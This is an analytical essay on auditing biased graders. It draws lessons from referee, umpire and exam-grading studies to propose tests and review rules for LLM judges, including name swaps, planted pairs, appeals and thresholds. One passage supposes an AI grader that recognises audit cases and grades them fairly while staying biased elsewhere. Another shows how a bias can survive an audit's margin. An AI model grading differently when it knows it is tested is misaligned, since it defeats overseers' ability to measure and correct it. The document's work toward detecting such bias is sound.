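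Reviewers can also create a false difference by how they choose which correct non-calls to list. Suppose referees miss ten fouls by each team, and the reviewers list 90 correct non-calls for the home team but only 40 for the visitors. Missed fouls would then make up 10% of the home team's listed non-calls and 20% of the visitors', although the referees treated both teams alike. Guan and Zhou point out that any comparison using correct non-calls depends on reviewers choosing them in the same way for both groups. Pelechrinis left out correct non-calls because the number listed per game rose from 6.4 in 2015 to almost 14 in 2022. This problem is less likely to affect the result on race than a comparison of home and visiting teams, because reviewers would have had to choose differently depending on the combination of the referee's race and the player's.

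A more obvious objection is that the league grades its own referees. Mocan and Osborne-Christenson reply that the reviewing office is separate from the referees' union and from the office that trains referees, so it has no evident reason to grade referees generously. But the reviewers still work for the league, and they know what the referee decided and who won.

The standard of proof is probably a bigger limitation. Reviewers mark a decision as incorrect only when the video evidence is "clear and conclusive", and otherwise count it as correct. A referee who favoured one team only on ambiguous contact could therefore have a perfect record in these reports. They can help detect a bias strong enough to cause provable errors, but they are of little use for the calls on which referees have the most discretion.

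### Too many scores just above the pass mark

Auditors can sometimes find favouritism without regrading anything. If a grader raises scores to help people pass, too few scores will fall just below the pass mark and too many just above it. Economists call the surplus above the mark "bunching".

In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues looked for this bias in New York's Regents exams, which high school students need to pass to graduate. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the main pass marks were 55 and 65. Teachers at the students' own schools graded the exams, which included essays and other open questions. From 2004 to 2010, in the core subjects, teachers inflated more than 40% of the scores that would otherwise have been just below a pass mark, or about 6% of all the tests.

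The baseline is a smooth distribution of scores. Students could hardly aim for exactly 65, because only graders had the chart that converted points into final scores. Dee and colleagues used each student's first attempt, since students who retake an exam until they pass would also create a surplus of scores above the passing mark. They also allowed for spikes that the conversion chart produced.

Two reforms support their explanation. The state had required schools to re-score maths and science exams with scores between 60 and 64. When it ended re-scoring near the pass marks in 2011, the manipulation fell by about 80%. It disappeared in 2012, when teachers from other schools took over the grading at central locations. If the bunching had come from the students, changing the graders should not have removed it.

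A bias this large takes few cases to detect. Suppose 100 scores would normally fall just below the mark and 100 just above. If teachers raise 40 of the lower scores above the mark, 60 remain below and 140 are above, a 30–70 split. The formula gives a sample size of 49 to detect that split. But the test can't show which scores were inflated, because a 65 that began as a 64 looks like any other 65.

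The Regents results also show why auditors should compare groups at the same distance from the pass mark. Teachers inflated the scores of Black and Hispanic students more often than those of other students because a larger share of Black and Hispanic students scored near a pass mark. The difference largely disappeared among students who were equally close to it. An auditor who compared only overall rates could have concluded that teachers favoured particular ethnic groups.

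An auditor could use the same test on an AI grader that scores answers against a pass mark. LLM judges tend to use only a few distinct scores, which creates bumps in the distribution of scores even without favouritism. Moving the pass mark in the prompt would help distinguish these bumps from favouritism, because a bump caused by favouritism should move with the pass mark.

### Giving an AI grader the same case twice

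An auditor of AI graders can present the same two answers twice, swap only the authors' names, and see whether the verdict changes. The quality gap is the same both times, so the auditor doesn't need to estimate what a fair grader would have done, and it doesn't matter whether one author is better on average.

Grading each pair twice, with the names exchanged, also reduces the sample size. Suppose the author's name triggers the bias of 0.1s and the grader makes no random errors. Exchanging the names then changes the verdict on the 8% of pairs with gaps under 0.1s, always in favour of the same name. If changes were equally likely in either direction, six out of six would go the same way only 3% of the time. With about 100 pairs, the auditor has an 80% chance of seeing at least six changes. If the grader instead makes fresh random errors of 0.68s on every run, the auditor needs about 470 pairs,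 compared with 1,800 when each pair is graded only once.

Soumik used the same kind of pairing to test ways of reducing bias in LLM judges. He applied every method to the same 400 comparisons, so he could detect differences of four or five percentage points in agreement with human graders. With a separate sample of 400 for each method, he could have detected only differences of at least nine or ten points.

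Rerunning an unchanged case is less informative. Yang and colleagues found that repeated runs of one judge tend to make the same mistakes. On one benchmark, the correlation between errors was about 0.7 for MiniMax judges and at least 0.94 for Qwen3 judges. If the correlation is ρ, five runs are equivalent to 5/(1 + 4ρ) independent runs, or about 1.3 for MiniMax and at most 1.05 for Qwen3. Running 100 cases five times each is therefore equivalent to running at most about 130 cases once. Reruns are still useful for measuring how often verdicts change by chance.

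### Hiding or changing the author's name

Names can have a large effect on grades. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had three commercial models grade blog posts with true labels, false labels or none. The label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, regardless of who wrote the post. False labels shifted preferences by up to 50 percentage points and could reverse the ranking.

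That experiment can't separate a judge's preference for itself from its opinion of a well-known brand. Chae and colleagues avoided this problem by using the labels "own" and "other", which named no model. They also compared the labelled scores with the scores the judges had given without labels. Six of the ten judges raised scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the "other" label. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores under "own", and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores under "other". Without the unlabelled scores, these three kinds of favouritism would have looked the same.

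Chae and colleagues repeated the test on research proposals, which the judges scored out of ten. The "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points and also raised novelty scores, but it lowered feasibility scores by about 0.1. An auditor who looked only at feasibility would have found a bias in the opposite direction.

Removing the name doesn't hide the author completely, because a judge may recognise its own writing. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this using questions with known answers about long passages. They focused on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right. Judges that could pick out their own answer were more likely to prefer it. Replacing just two words of that answer with synonyms made the judges recognise it less often and choose the correct answer more often. The same edits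 had much less effect when a judge compared two other models' answers, so the result isn't explained by the edits making the answer worse.

Mahbub and Feng then had each judge rewrite the other model's answer in the judge's own words, so that both answers had the same style. They expected this to reduce self-preference further, but it increased. Once the styles matched, the judges seem to have chosen the answer they agreed with. That may reflect mistakes about the question rather than bias. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their stand-in comparison to this set-up, most of the apparent self-preference disappeared. Mahbub and Feng also dropped every pair on which the judge changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. This removed many near-ties, so their results mostly describe clearer cases.

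### Planting pairs of known quality

Auditors can also write pairs for which they know the right verdict. In 50 of Soumik's pairs, one answer had the same content as the other but was almost three times as long, so an unbiased judge should have called a tie. Llama 3.3-70B chose the longer answer more often than the shorter one by 44 percentage points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so by 40. Claude Sonnet 4 favored the shorter answer by 12 points. With 50 pairs, that is a difference of only six verdicts, which could easily be chance unless the judge called most of the other pairs ties.

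Soumik added 25 pairs in which the shorter answer had been cut off and the longer one was better. All five judges got at least 88% of these right. Such pairs are a useful control because a judge that always preferred short answers would get every one wrong.

Planted pairs need to be balanced for answer order. The longer answer came first in 34 of the 50 pairs, so a judge biased toward the first answer would have seemed biased toward longer answers. Showing every pair in both orders prevents this.

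### Wrong guesses and false alarms

An auditor has to guess which side the grader favours, and a partly wrong guess weakens the test. Suppose the auditor suspects that a grader favours both of a company's models, but it favours only one. If both models appear equally often, the company's win rate is 52% instead of 54%, and the number of comparisons needed rises from 1,225 to 4,900. Some biases are also hard to guess. *Study: NBA Refs Are Friendlier To Underdogs In Final Minutes* (Edelstein, 2025) describes research on the Last Two Minute reports that found fewer incorrect calls against underdogs than against favourites, although people expect referees to favour home teams and stars.

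Testing many guesses makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, a completely fair grader has a 64% chance of failing at least one. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. For 20 guesses, this less than doubles the number of comparisons needed for each, from 1,225 to about 2,330.

Pelechrinis ran into this problem when he tested 106 NBA players separately. Referees' mistakes significantly helped 12 and significantly hurt seven, but chance would produce about five in each direction. He calculated that chance would produce 12 or more only about 0.7% of the time, compared with 28% for seven or more. So referees probably did favour some players, but several of the 12 may be false positives, and the calculation can't show which. It also treats the players' results as independent, although a mistake that helps one player usually hurts an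 opponent.

Auditors can use half of the data to look for suspicious patterns and the other half to test them. They can also commit to a test in advance, as Guan and Zhou did when they registered their main analysis before comparing the tracking data with the league's grades.

These methods can fail if the grader behaves differently when it is being tested. If an AI grader recognises half of the audit cases and judges those fairly, the excess falls from four points to two, and the auditor again needs 4,900 comparisons. If it recognises all of them, no sample is large enough to reveal the bias. Planted pairs are the easiest to recognise because they can look artificial, but they are harder to spot when mixed into ordinary work that they resemble. Verdicts that the grader gave before anyone planned an audit are safer to use, though the grader may have expected one anyway. But the auditor then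 has only one verdict on each pair and needs another way to determine what a fair grader would have decided.

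## What do graders do when their calls are checked?

Graders who expect their calls to be checked may change which mistakes they make as well as how many. Researchers and analysts have compared officials' calls in tennis, baseball and basketball before and after outsiders began checking them in a new way.

### Appeals to Hawk-Eye in tennis

Professional tennis began letting players appeal line calls to Hawk-Eye in March 2006. Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires' Calls?* (2024) traces the change to disputed calls against Serena Williams at the 2004 US Open. Players get two or three challenges per set and keep any that succeed. After each challenge, a large screen shows everyone in the stadium where the ball landed. Hawk-Eye's average error is 3.6 millimetres.

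*Human Responses to AI Oversight* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2025) compares 109 men's matches without appeals to 589 with them. Hawk-Eye was already tracking the ball for television before appeals began, so the researchers knew where the ball landed in both sets of matches, and commentators could already point out an umpire's mistakes. The comparison therefore measures the effect on umpires of being overruled, rather than of being filmed.

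Before appeals were introduced, umpires got 13.9% of calls wrong when the ball landed within 100 mm of the line. With appeals, the error rate fell by 8%, or 1.1 percentage points, although the drop isn't statistically significant after adjusting for factors such as the ball's distance from the line. On balls that landed out by less than 20 mm, errors rose by 34%. The table gives approximate error rates for the closest calls, calculated from the study's averages.

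| Balls within 20 mm of the line | Without appeals | With appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Landed out, but umpires called them in | 25% | 34% |
| Landed in, but umpires called them out | 40% | 36% |
| All wrong calls | 33% | 35% |
| All balls called in | 43% | 49% |

Umpires were no more accurate on these balls than before, but they called more of them in. In the threshold model, they moved their cut-off by almost a fifth of their standard error. The change helped whoever had hit the ball, so it didn't favour either player overall. It also nearly cancelled an older lean towards calling balls out. Before appeals were introduced, about 52% of these balls landed in, but umpires called only 43% in. Almog and colleagues cite earlier research that found the same lean at Wimbledon in 2007. That finding fits experiments in which moving objects appear shifted in their direction of travel.

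The change probably happened because one kind of mistake had become more awkward to correct. If an umpire calls a ball in and Hawk-Eye shows that it was out, the challenger wins the point, which is the right result. But if an umpire wrongly calls a ball out, the rally has already stopped and can't resume. The umpire must decide whether the challenger's opponent had a real chance of returning the ball. If so, the players replay the point, and otherwise the challenger wins it. Either decision may anger a player in front of a full stadium.

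Almog and colleagues used the umpires' calls to estimate the added unpleasantness of being overruled. They first used the matches without appeals to work out how much effort accurate judging takes, assuming that umpires had minded both kinds of mistake equally. Then, assuming that the balls were no harder to judge after appeals began, they calculated how unpleasant being overruled would have to be for a rational umpire to make the calls seen in the later matches.

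Suppose umpires give an ordinary uncorrected mistake a weight of 1. They then give a weight of about 1.37 to being overruled after wrongly calling a ball out, and about 0.90 to being overruled after wrongly calling a ball in, which is not reliably different from 1. The finding that umpires came to care 37% more about wrongly calling balls out is based on the first figure and applies only to mistakes that players challenge. Players challenged about 45% of wrong "out" calls, so the weight on the average wrong "out" call rose by roughly 17%.

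The researchers inferred umpires' dislike of being overruled from the calls themselves, so any other reason for calling more balls in would also appear in their model as that dislike. The shift took more than a year to develop fully, which could mean that umpires were learning from bad experiences or that umpiring was slowly changing for some other reason. A senior official told the researchers that nobody had instructed umpires to call more close balls in. The comparison also relies on only seven tournaments without appeals.

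The results differed between serves and other shots. Within 100 mm of the line, the error rate on serves did not change, while the rate on other shots fell by 2.3 percentage points, or 17%. Within 20 mm, the error rate on serves rose by 7.3 points, or 23%, while the change for other shots was too small to distinguish from chance. Umpires know when a serve is coming and roughly where it will land, so most were probably already concentrating hard on serves. Their attention can wander during a rally, and the threat of an appeal may have made them more alert. On the closest serves they had little accuracy left to gain, so the threat mainly changed which mistakes they made.

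The shift was also clearer in the early rounds, where tournaments use less skilled umpires. Early rounds also matter less, but the researchers found no similar difference between major and minor tournaments, so skill is the more likely explanation. Less skilled umpires are unsure about more calls, and when they are unsure, trying to avoid the worse mistake can affect their decision.

Even so, Daniel Martin, one of the researchers, told Kellogg Insight that final decisions in tennis are far better than they were before appeals. The study's figures support this. Players challenged more than 40% of wrong calls within 100 mm of the line, so the share of calls that were wrong and stood fell from about 14% to roughly 7%.

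### A smaller margin for error in baseball

In tennis, appeals changed the consequences of a mistake. In 2025, Major League Baseball instead changed which calls counted as mistakes when it graded its umpires, without changing the strike zone. This was part of a labour agreement that the league and the umpires' union reached in December 2024, according to CBS Sports' *MLB changed its evaluation of umpires* (2025).

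The old margin covered only the outside of the zone's edge, as an editor's note in FanGraphs' *Strike Zone Update Part 2* (2025) explains. CBS Sports and others wrongly reported that it had been two inches on either side.

| Umpire's wrong call | Grading until 2024 | Grading from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Strike, on a pitch outside the zone | No error within 2 inches of the edge | No error within 0.75 inches |
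| Ball, on a pitch inside the zone | Always an error | No error within 0.75 inches |

Under the old rule, an umpire who was unsure about a pitch near the edge could safely call a strike. The new rule removed most of that protection and for the first time excused some wrongly called balls. Umpires who cared about their grades should have responded by calling fewer strikes just inside and just outside the edge.

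Umpires were more likely to call balls in 2025 than in 2024. Sports Illustrated's *Yes, MLB's Strike Zone Is Shrinking* reports that, up to 25 May of each season, the share of pitches outside the zone that umpires called strikes when batters let them pass fell from 6.17% to 4.95%. According to FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update*, accuracy inside the zone fell by 1.7 percentage points over the full 2025 season, by far the largest drop since tracking began. The shift towards calling balls grew as the season went on, so it wasn't just a result of early-season adjustment.

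Umpires make about 145 ball and strike calls per game, 68% of them on pitches outside the zone. These figures imply about 1.2 fewer wrongly called strikes and 0.8 more wrongly called balls per game. Overall accuracy reached a record 92.83%, up from 92.53% in 2024 but almost unchanged from 92.81% in 2023. More of the umpires' mistakes favoured batters than in 2023.

Two fewer called strikes per game is a modest response. By the calculation used earlier for home pitchers, it equals moving each edge of the zone inwards by about a fifth of an inch, while the margin outside the zone shrank by 1.25 inches. Most umpires had probably been trying to call the true zone and used the margin only when they were unsure.

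Other things were pushing umpires towards calling more balls. Their accuracy on pitches inside the zone had already fallen in each of the previous three seasons. Because batters let more balls pass than strikes, an umpire who can't tell whether a pitch was a strike will usually be right to call a ball, whatever the margin. The league had tested ABS during spring training in 2025 and was expected to adopt it in 2026. Younger umpires had more experience with such systems.

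Wrongly called strikes had been falling under the old margin, from 9.8% of pitches outside the zone in 2015 to 6.17% in 2024, an average of 0.4 percentage points a year. The drop in 2025 was three times as large, so the earlier trend alone is unlikely to explain it. The new grading rule probably caused a good part of the drop, but the upcoming arrival of ABS could have had a similar effect at the same time.

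Separating the two causes would require sorting calls by their exact distance from the edge of the zone. If the margin mattered most, wrongly called strikes should have decreased mainly between 0.75 and 2 inches outside the zone, where they had just started to count as errors. The published comparison uses a band as wide as a baseball, which is too coarse to show this. It would also be hard to settle the question with data from another season, because the league redefined the zone for ABS in 2026, as NBC Sports reported.

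### NBA referees and a bias that reviewers missed

The tennis and baseball checks examined individual calls, so they could miss a small bias towards one group. *Racial Discrimination Among NBA Referees* (Price and Wolfers, 2007) looked for racial bias among referees who were already closely supervised. An observer attended every game and reviewed video clips with the referees afterwards, and the league's ratings decided who would officiate in the playoffs.

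Price and Wolfers used box scores (statistical summaries of each game) covering more than a quarter of a million player performances since 1991. A box score lists each player's fouls and the three referees, but not which referee called which foul. They therefore tested whether the difference in fouls between Black and white players changed with the number of white referees. Player race had no apparent influence on which referees worked a game, so a change in that difference would suggest bias.

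Black players' foul rate relative to white players' was higher by 0.12 to 0.21 fouls per 48 minutes (a full game), or 2.5% to 4.5%, when all three referees were white than when none were. *Racial Discrimination Among NBA Referees* (2010), the published version, acknowledges that this comparison can't show which referees were responsible. White players' foul rates varied more with the referees' race than Black players' did.

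A bias of 0.18 fouls per 48 minutes would give a player one extra foul every five or six full games. An observer reviewing calls one by one could hardly notice that, but the effect adds up across a team. Price and Wolfers estimated that changing the race of one referee typically changed a team's chance of winning by about one percentage point, although they based this on one of their larger estimates of the bias.

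The bias doesn't seem to have been concentrated in the most subjective decisions. According to BYU News, it was also about 4% for flagrant and technical fouls, which depend more on the referee's interpretation. But these fouls are rare, and the estimates for them are imprecise.

The league rejected the study when The New York Times put it on the front page in May 2007. CBS News' *Study On Race Calls Foul On NBA Referees* reported a league executive's objection that box scores don't show which referee made each call. The league had commissioned its own analysis from the Segal Company, a consulting firm that used about 148,000 calls by identified referees. Segal found that a model using the past foul rates of players, teams and referees explained 14% of the variation in calls, and that adding race did not change that figure.

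Having individual calls was an advantage, but the share of variation explained is a poor test for a small bias. Players' foul rates have a standard deviation of about 3.3 per 48 minutes. If bias raised or lowered every player's rate by 0.09, the gap between the players it hurt and the players it helped would be 0.18. Yet the bias would explain less than 0.1% of the variation, and the total share explained would still round to 14%.

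Segal also argued that what matters is whether calls are correct, and found that accuracy did not differ materially between combinations of referee and player race. That is stronger evidence against an obvious bias. But reviewers may accept either call when contact is ambiguous, and checking the fouls that referees called doesn't reveal the ones they missed. Mocan and Osborne-Christenson later found favouritism only in missed fouls.

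Wolfers saw the league's statistical output and replied in *Understanding the NBA Analysis* (2007) that two of the league's three relevant models showed significant own-race bias and that the third failed to allow for players' different styles. Price and Wolfers later reanalysed the league's data in *Biased Referees?* (2012). The economist David Berri wrote in Time that this reanalysis confirmed their original result.

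Berri was one of three experts who had reviewed both analyses for The New York Times and preferred the academic one. Editor & Publisher reported that the newspaper later admitted one of the three was not independent. But the main weakness in the league's case is statistical and doesn't depend on the experts' opinions.

### After the publicity

In *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias*, Pope, Price and Wolfers (2014) repeated the analysis with newer seasons to see whether the publicity had changed anything. The table shows how many more fouls per 48 minutes referees called on players when all three referees were of the other race than when all three were of the player's own race.

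| Seasons | Extra fouls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1991/92 to 2002/03 | 0.182 | 0.062 |
| 2003/04 to 2006/07 | 0.230 | 0.093 |
| 2007/08 to 2010/11 | 0.000 | 0.089 |

The bias was at least as large in the four seasons just before the publicity (second row) as in the original data, whereas a chance finding would probably have shrunk.

The evidence that the bias then disappeared is weaker than the estimate of zero suggests. That estimate has a margin of error of about 0.17 either way, so a bias almost as large as the original remains possible. The drop from the second period to the third is significant only at the 10% level. The difference between the last period and the two earlier ones combined is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of significance at the usual 5% level.

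If the bias did fall, staff changes don't seem to explain it. The 11 referees who left or worked much less after 2007 had been no more biased than their colleagues, and the 12 new ones were no less biased. The share of mixed-race crews stayed at about 73%. League administrators told the researchers that the league had not discussed the study with its referees or changed their training or incentives. But the league was publicly denying any bias, so it had little reason to admit to correcting it.

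Pope and colleagues concluded in 2014 that referees had most likely adjusted their own decisions after learning about the bias. The published version, *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias*, is more cautious and also mentions pressure from the league and the possibility that players changed their behaviour. Referees may have corrected an unconscious bias once they knew about it, or curbed a deliberate one because it had become riskier. The publicity drew attention to a pattern across thousands of games that the existing reviews of individual calls had not been designed to find.

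### What an AI grader could learn from an audit

Overruling an LLM judge's mistakes won't by itself change how it grades, because it has no career or reputation to protect. A published report of its bias won't change its verdicts either, unless somebody adds that information to its prompt or training data. Checking is more likely to change the judge when developers use the audit results to train it, because training then rewards whatever the audit counts as correct. We have to infer from how training works how far the behaviour of umpires carries over to such a judge.

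Suppose an audit excuses any verdict on a pair of answers whose quality gap is less than 0.2s, where s is the standard deviation of the gaps, because experts often disagree about such pairs. If a judge measures quality exactly but has a constant bias of 0.2s, the bias changes its verdicts only within that margin. The audit then records no errors, even though the favoured side wins 58% of comparisons when the two sides are equally good on average. Training on the audit would not penalise the bias, so the judge could keep a bias it already had without any intention to deceive.

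A stricter audit would help, but it could also make the remaining bias harder to find. Baseball's outside margin shrank from 2 inches to 0.75. If the audit's margin shrank in the same proportion, it would fall to 0.075s. A judge with a bias of that size would give the favoured side 53% of wins. Testing for that imbalance would take about 2,200 comparisons, compared with about 310 at the original margin.

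An audit that checks only one kind of mistake could shift errors toward the other kind, as appeals did in tennis. Suppose a developer rechecks only the answers that a judge has passed and trains it to avoid passing bad ones. Failing an answer then becomes the safe choice in close cases, so more good answers will fail. The audited error rate may drop while total errors stay the same or rise. An unbalanced set of audit cases could have a similar effect. If 68% of the answers are bad, a judge that can't tell good from bad will be right 68% of the time by failing everything.

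Developers could also train a judge on its overall pattern of verdicts, for example by penalising it for giving one company's models more wins than a trusted baseline predicts. This could reduce a bias even if every individual verdict was defensible. But it would work only for the groups developers thought to compare, so a judge that stopped favouring one company's models might still favour longer answers.

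## Which rules leave a biased grader less room?

Developers can also leave a grader as it is and change the rules it works under. Sports have tried many such rules, which differ most in who decides the closest calls.

### Appeals

Under baseball's 2026 rules for the automated ball-strike system (ABS), players must decide whether to challenge a call without help from their managers or coaches. Each team starts with two challenges, keeps any that succeed, and has at least one at the start of each extra inning, according to Baseball Savant. ABS judges a challenged pitch afresh, however close it was to the edge of the zone.

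Players made 10,557 challenges in the first regular season with ABS, an average of 4.35 per game, according to Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). ABS overturned 5,686 of those calls, or 54%. Catchers won 59% of their appeals, batters 49%, and pitchers, who rarely appealed, 40%. Players appealed only 2.6% of ball and strike calls in the first three weeks, according to CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors*.

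Players choose which calls to appeal, so the 54% is not the umpires' error rate. At their 2025 accuracy, umpires would get about ten of a game's roughly 145 calls wrong. ABS overturned 2.3 calls per game, so appeals probably corrected between a fifth and a quarter of the mistakes. The estimate is rough because the league redefined the strike zone for 2026.

The success rate depends heavily on how sure players want to be before they appeal. Let p be the player's estimate of the chance that the call was wrong, G the value of overturning it, and V the value of saving the challenge for later. An appeal is worth making when

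p × G > (1 − p) × V.

As the game nears its end, V falls towards zero, so players should appeal more doubtful calls. This fits the figures up to mid-June in Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026), where teams with two challenges left won 60% of their appeals in the first inning and 36% in the ninth. Umpires can hardly have improved that much during a game. But Associated Press' *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (2026) reports that teams appealed more often in the playoffs than in the regular season, and batters still won a larger share of theirs. Players may have been getting better at appealing.

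The success rate of appeals can also hide favouritism. Suppose home batters appeal 10 strike calls and win 5, while visiting batters appeal 20 and win 10. Both succeed half the time, even though ABS corrected twice as many mistakes against the visitors. Hit rates in police searches can mislead in much the same way.

Appeals work best against mistakes that a player can see. The home bias in baseball moves each edge of the strike zone by about a tenth of an inch, which a batter can't reliably notice, so most of the calls it changes will probably stand. When a player does appeal one, ABS applies the same zone to both teams. A calculating umpire would have the most freedom once a team had lost both its challenges. Researchers could look for this by comparing calls on similar pitches before and after the team loses its second challenge, adjusting for the inning.

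An appeal takes only 15 to 20 seconds, but appeals favor teams that are good at them. Baseball Savant calculates that the Cincinnati Reds gained a net 16.8 runs from overturned calls over the season and Cleveland lost 13.4. At ten runs per win, that gap is worth about three wins. Some of the gap depends on which mistakes umpires happened to make, but a team that appeals badly leaves more of the mistakes against it uncorrected.

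An appeal system for AI graders would need someone who notices a wrong verdict and wants it corrected. If a benchmark published its verdicts, a developer whose model had lost a comparison could appeal. In best-of-N selection, the user sees only the winning answer, so nobody has a reason to defend the rejected ones.

The system would also need a better measure than the original verdict. For code and mathematics, a test suite or a reference solution could provide one. For an essay, an appeal from one LLM judge to another of similar quality would mostly replace one opinion with another. Where a better measure exists, baseball's rule that a failed appeal uses up a challenge is worth copying, because it gives developers a reason not to contest every defeat.

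### Thresholds for overturning a call

Football and cricket also use technology to correct officials, but they let the official's original decision stand in the closest cases. The *Video Assistant Referee (VAR) protocol* from IFAB, the board that writes football's laws, lets a decision change only if the video shows a "clear and obvious error". IFAB's *VARs Experiment Protocol (Summary)*, written for the first trials, phrased the test as "was the decision clearly wrong?" UEFA's *European football aligns on refereeing matters ahead of 2026/27 season* repeats that VAR is for blatant mistakes, and treats a long review as a sign that the original decision wasn't such a mistake.

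One advantage of VAR over appeals is that the video official checks every goal, penalty and red card automatically, so no player has to notice the mistake. But the video official can only recommend a review, and the referee makes the final decision. On subjective matters such as the force of a tackle, the referee will normally watch the replay and judge the incident again, so a biased referee gets to decide the same case twice.

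More of a grader's bias survives such a review when the grader makes smaller random errors. In the running example, a grader adds 0.1s to the favoured side's merit (s is the standard deviation of the quality gaps), and that side wins 54% of comparisons. Suppose a reviewer measures every gap exactly but reverses only verdicts that are wrong by more than 0.2s. If the grader makes no random errors, its bias changes only verdicts with gaps under 0.1s, so the review reverses none of them. If it has a random error of 0.68s, its bias also changes verdicts with much wider gaps, which the review can reverse. The favoured side then wins 53.3% of comparisons without the review and 50.9% with it.

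For the 2026/27 season, football widened the list of decisions that VAR may review to include red cards that result from a clearly incorrect second yellow card, and cards shown to the wrong player, whichever team the offender plays for (IFAB, *Law changes 2026/27*, 2026). Competitions may also add corner kicks, if the referee can correct a clear mistake without delaying the restart. IFAB's *Circular 32* describes these incidents as relatively rare and records an agreement that a review of the whole protocol would be worthwhile, ten years after its introduction.

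The changes do little about the home bias in yellow cards, which VAR had hardly affected in Germany. VAR still can't review a single yellow card unless the referee shows it to the wrong player, and it can't review a referee's failure to show a second yellow card. It can therefore now correct a referee who is clearly too harsh on a visiting player who already has a yellow card, but not one who is too lenient with a home player in the same position.

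Cricket defines its threshold more exactly. A batter is out leg before wicket (lbw) if the ball hits the batter's leg and would otherwise have hit the stumps, subject to some conditions about where it bounced and struck. Teams can appeal an lbw decision to a ball-tracking system. If the system finds the case marginal, the umpire's decision stands, a rule usually called "umpire's call" (Sportstar). A decision of not out is reversed only if the system predicts that more than half the ball would have hit the target area (Muthu, 2021, *ICC cricket committee makes key change to lbw reviews in DRS*). In 2021 the International Cricket Council (ICC), the sport's governing body, raised the top of that area from the bottom to the top of the bails, the small pieces of wood that rest on the stumps.

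If the system predicts that a quarter of the ball's width would have hit the wicket, the umpire's original decision stands, whether it was out or not out. A cricket ball is about 7.2 centimetres across, so review would uphold either decision within a band about 3.6 centimetres wide. An umpire could give every visiting batter out on such balls and every home batter not out, and no review would overturn those decisions.

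The India captain Virat Kohli complained in 2021 that the umpire's call rule was confusing, and suggested that a batter should be out if any part of the ball would have hit the stumps. *Umpire's call upheld as ICC makes DRS tweaks* reports that the ICC kept the rule anyway. Kohli's version would remove the umpire's discretion on appealed decisions, because the same prediction would always give the same verdict.

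A threshold makes sense when the reviewer is hardly more accurate than the official. Cricket's tracking system has to predict where the ball would have gone after hitting the leg, and reversing a decision on a weak prediction could replace a right verdict with a wrong one. But umpire's call leaves the closest cases to the umpire, so any bias the umpire has can affect them. Under ABS, the system's measurement error can settle those cases instead, and there is no obvious reason for it to favour either team. The ABS approach is therefore better for limiting bias, even on pitches where the cameras are no more accurate than the umpire.

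A developer who lets people overrule an LLM judge only when it is plainly wrong has in effect adopted cricket's umpire's call rule. The developer could instead have a reviewer judge each selected case without seeing the LLM's verdict, and let the reviewer's decision stand. This requires a full judgement rather than a quick check for obvious mistakes, and it helps only if the reviewer does not share the LLM's bias.

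### Automating every call

In 2025 Wimbledon went further than appeals and replaced its line judges with Hawk-Eye, as most other big tournaments had already done. The system calls every ball, so players don't need to notice mistakes or ration their challenges. An official who wanted to favour a player would have no say over whether a ball was in, however close it was.

Umpires still have some discretion when the electronic system fails. Fendrich (2025), in *Wimbledon blames human error for glaring mistake by electronic system*, describes a match in which someone accidentally switched Hawk-Eye off for three points. Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova of Russia was one point from winning a game when a shot by Sonay Kartal of Britain landed out but wasn't called. The chair umpire had the point replayed, and Kartal won the game. Pavlyuchenkova, who went on to win the match, thought the decision showed bias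 towards the home player. The club's chief executive assumed that the umpire hadn't seen the ball properly. Wimbledon then changed the system so that operators could no longer switch the tracking off by hand.

The replay favored Pavlyuchenkova's opponent, because the ball was out and a correct call would have given Pavlyuchenkova the game. Automated grading also needs a fallback rule, and a careless one can introduce bias. In an experiment by Yang and colleagues, pairs of LLM judges debated which of two answers was better. When the software could not read a judge's first verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A. It did not record how often this happened, so nobody can tell how much the default affected the results. A safer fallback would rerun the case or leave it out, and log the failure either way.

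Automation works only where a rule turns a measurement into a verdict, as when a program is graded on whether it passes its tests. No such rule decides whether an essay is persuasive. Developers can still automate part of the essay's grade, for example by having software count the words or check that the citations exist, and leave only the rest to the judge.

### Panels of graders

When no instrument can settle a case, organisers can dilute a biased grader's influence by adding more graders. Suppose two fair judges give a gymnast 8.8 and 9.0. A third judge thinks the routine deserves 8.9 but awards 9.9 to help the gymnast. The mean rises from 8.90 to 9.23, while the median, or middle score, rises only from 8.9 to 9.0. The gymnast would therefore beat a rival on 9.1 if the panel used the mean, but not if it used the median.

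Against a rival on 8.95, it wins under both rules. The biased judge didn't need to exaggerate much under the median, where a mark of 9.0 would have been enough, while the mean would have required a mark above 9.05. The median limits large favours, but a small, inconspicuous one can still decide a close contest.

This weakness is general. A judge's bias moves the median only when that judge's mark is the middle one. With three equally careful judges and independent errors, this happens about a third of the time if the bias is small, so a bias of b raises the median by about b/3 on average, as much as it raises the mean. As the bias grows, the judge's mark is less often the middle one, so further increases in bias have little effect on the median. The table gives the average effect in units of t, the standard deviation of each judge's error.

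| One judge's bias | Average rise in the mean of three | Average rise in the median of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2t | 0.07t | 0.07t |
| t | 0.33t | 0.31t |
| 2t | 0.67t | 0.49t |
| 5t | 1.67t | 0.56t |

A small bias also shifts the trimmed mean used in figure skating. With nine judges, it moves the trimmed mean by about b/9, as much as it moves the plain mean. This helps explain why trimming did so little to limit the French judge's influence at the 2026 Olympics. Medians protect against large biases but make every result slightly less precise. With three fair judges, the median has a standard error of 0.67t, compared with 0.58t for the mean.

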